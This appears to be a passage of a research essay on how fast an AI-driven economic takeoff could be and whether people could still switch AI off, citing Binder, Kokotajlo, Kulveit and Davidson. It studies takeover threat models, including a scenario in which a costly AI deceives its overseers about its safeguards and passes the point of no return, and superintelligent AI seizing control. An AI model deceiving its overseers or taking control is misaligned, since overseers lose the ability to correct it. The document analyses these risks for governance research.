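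The first doubling would take longer than later ones, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover, using energy production as a proxy for the size of the economy. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, energy production doubles 4.3 years after full automation and again 2.3 years later. In the fastest of the basic scenarios, with no construction delay and no rise in consumption, it takes 3.8 years to quadruple and then 1.1 years to double again. If world output followed energy production, a four-year doubling would finish well before any one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would count as slow even on the strict reading.

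Robot manufacturing is another constraint. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West. The existing supply of precision gears for robot joints would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand suddenly became enormous, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year after three years, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Three million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about 13 million people, and the world has more than three billion workers. However, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and robots that helped build more robots would eventually speed it up.

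These delays would lengthen the boom but might not delay the danger. AI research depends more on computers than on steel, so AI could keep improving while the first robot factories were under construction. Binder also starts counting at full automation, by which time AI may already be capable of taking control. People can use the years it takes to double energy production to respond only if they still control the AI when those years begin.

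### The rising cost of switching AI off

Suppose they do control it and could switch off every AI system in the world. The cost would depend on AI's share of the economy. That share rises very quickly in the substitution model, where AI output triples every year and human output grows at 3%. The last column uses the other version of the model, in which people and AI produce more together than separately.

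| When people switch AI off | Output lost if AI simply adds to human output | Output lost if people and AI are more productive together |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the one-year doubling begins | 10% | 51% |
| One year before | 25% | 67% |
| As it begins | 50% | 81% |
| As it ends | 75% | 91% |

For comparison, world output fell by 2.7% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and US output fell by about a quarter over four years in the Great Depression. Shutting down AI a year before the one-year doubling would do damage similar to the Depression's, but to the whole world at once, even in the version with the smaller loss. If governments taxed AI's output at the same rate as everything else, they would also lose a quarter of their revenue.

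As in the earlier growth models, complementarity between people and AI lengthens the visible acceleration, but it also makes a shutdown more expensive. Two years before the one-year doubling, a shutdown costs five times as much in the second version as in the first. A long boom can therefore give people more time to intervene while making them less willing to do so.

Waiting for official statistics makes this worse. On the tripling path, in the simple version, switching off AI would already reduce world output by 16% to 25% by the time a clearly abnormal annual world figure is published.

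After an AI shutdown, people might produce less than they did before the boom, even though in principle they could produce at least as much without AI. Workers would have left their old professions, and students would have stopped training for jobs that they expected AI to take.

Governments could also choose a cheaper option than a complete shutdown, such as stopping companies from training new models or building more data centres while keeping the income from existing systems. Halting expansion one year before the one-year doubling would mean giving up a 52% rise in output over the following year, but people would keep what they already had. That would be enough if the danger came from the next generation of AI, but not if it came from systems already in use.

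Competition would make a halt hard to sustain. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and that if only the United States gave them up, China would gain a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, which is a military as well as a commercial advantage. Ajeya Cotra describes a late stage of automation at which every country relies completely on an automated military and AI systems would be able to take over easily. A government that switched off its AI at that stage would also disable its own military.

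### Losing influence without a single event

People could also lose the ability to intervene even if no AI seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power and institutions have less reason to look after them.

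Their main precedent is the rentier state, which gets its money from a source such as oil instead of taxing its citizens, and so can ignore them. Binder draws the same comparison: "Full automation could make every state a petrostate." Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income wouldn't solve this problem, because people living on the payment would depend on the government to continue it and, unlike workers, couldn't go on strike.

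Fast growth could hide this process. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people grow richer while AI makes more and more of the economic decisions. Someone watching output would see success. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud drew a comparison with the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. To detect such a shift, Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

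In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson doubts the argument for gradual disempowerment. He points out that people would still own the capital after they stopped earning wages, and that AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. He finds it hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose control if their AI told them the truth and did what they wanted. He can imagine all humans losing power even though developers have learned to make AI do what people intend, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

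Davidson also argues that people would have time to respond to a problem that develops gradually. They would understand it better as it developed and could use powerful AI to help, so he would leave most of the work until then.

A reply in the comments defending the paper says that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Britain still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in how they are spent. Another commenter objects that British kings did not lose their powers peacefully. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his execution.

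Davidson's objection is strong for the people at the top, because the paper does little to explain how they would lose control of AI that serves them faithfully. It is less reassuring for everyone else. If power became concentrated, most people could lose the ability to intervene years before the owners of AI did, and the owners might not want to stop. His advice to respond later also assumes that society could still bear the disruption of responding, which becomes less likely each year as dependence on AI grows.

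Resistance might come sooner. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the risk worse. In these scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked political conflict. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could be enough to cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, though he doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. A visible boom that threatened most people's jobs would be an obvious trigger. Resistance would probably work best early, while employers still need workers and governments still need human police and soldiers.

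### A boom that begins after control is lost

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* includes a scenario in which the economy passes Christiano's test but the warning is useless. A government and a leading technology company take over the country's main computing centres and build a human-level AI. It is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, but worse at handling objects, and it costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It helps convince the government that its safeguards are sufficient, and the point of no return passes soon afterwards.

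The economy hardly changes at first, because the AI costs over 300 times as much as a worker paid $30 an hour. At the two rates of price decline used earlier for such systems, the AI would take about two to eleven years to become competitive. The safeguards and a shortage of computing power slow growth further, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

Suppose people lose control in 2030, output doubles between 2032 and 2036, and the first one-year doubling begins in 2037. The statistics would show five years of extraordinary growth before that doubling, but the growth would come too late for people to regain control. Kokotajlo calls this a fast takeoff because he judges speed by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, many people are worried, the AI systems differ from one another, several projects are competing,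 and the world has already become strange. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but they matter more to whether people can respond.

The scenario shows that such a sequence is possible, not that it is likely. It needs an AI that is persuasive enough to deceive its overseers but too expensive to change the economy. That AI would rely on human-run power stations and chip factories for years, so people could still stop it if they discovered the deception during the boom. Kokotajlo assumes they wouldn't try, because they would believe the AI was safe.

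People could also lose control during a boom that doesn't meet the definition of slow takeoff. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes superintelligent AI directing robots, and perhaps coaching unskilled workers by phone, to build a robot economy. He expects competition to push countries towards this and thinks that by default it ends in AI takeover and human extinction. To skip the four-year doubling, such an economy would have to grow much faster than is possible with current technology in Binder's model. Cotra thinks AI might achieve this growth by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, which Lee thinks could take decades to develop.

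Whether the takeoff meets the four-year criterion therefore doesn't settle whether people can still intervene once growth is visibly fast:

| | Criterion met | Criterion not met |
|---|---|---|
| People can still intervene | Energy production doubles 4.3 years after full automation and again 2.3 years later. World output keeps pace, and better technology eventually brings a one-year doubling. People control the AI throughout the first doubling and still run many mines and chip factories. Evidence: Binder's industry data and Denain and Rivière's limits on robot production. | AI output quadruples every year. The one-year doubling begins 2.6 years after growth passes 5%, when switching off AI would cost a third of world output. A shutdown is painful but possible. Evidence: the substitution model, and the 4.7-fold growth in leading AI companies' revenue in 2025. |
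| People can no longer intervene | An AI that costs $10,000 an hour deceives its overseers in 2030. Output doubles between 2032 and 2036, before any one-year doubling. Evidence: Kokotajlo's thought experiment, and the tendency of new AI abilities to appear first in expensive systems. | Superintelligent AI invents much faster ways to produce things and takes control as its robots multiply. Growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. Evidence: Kokotajlo's forecast and Cotra's argument about self-replicating machines. Some young industries have grown this fast from a small base, but the world economy never has. |
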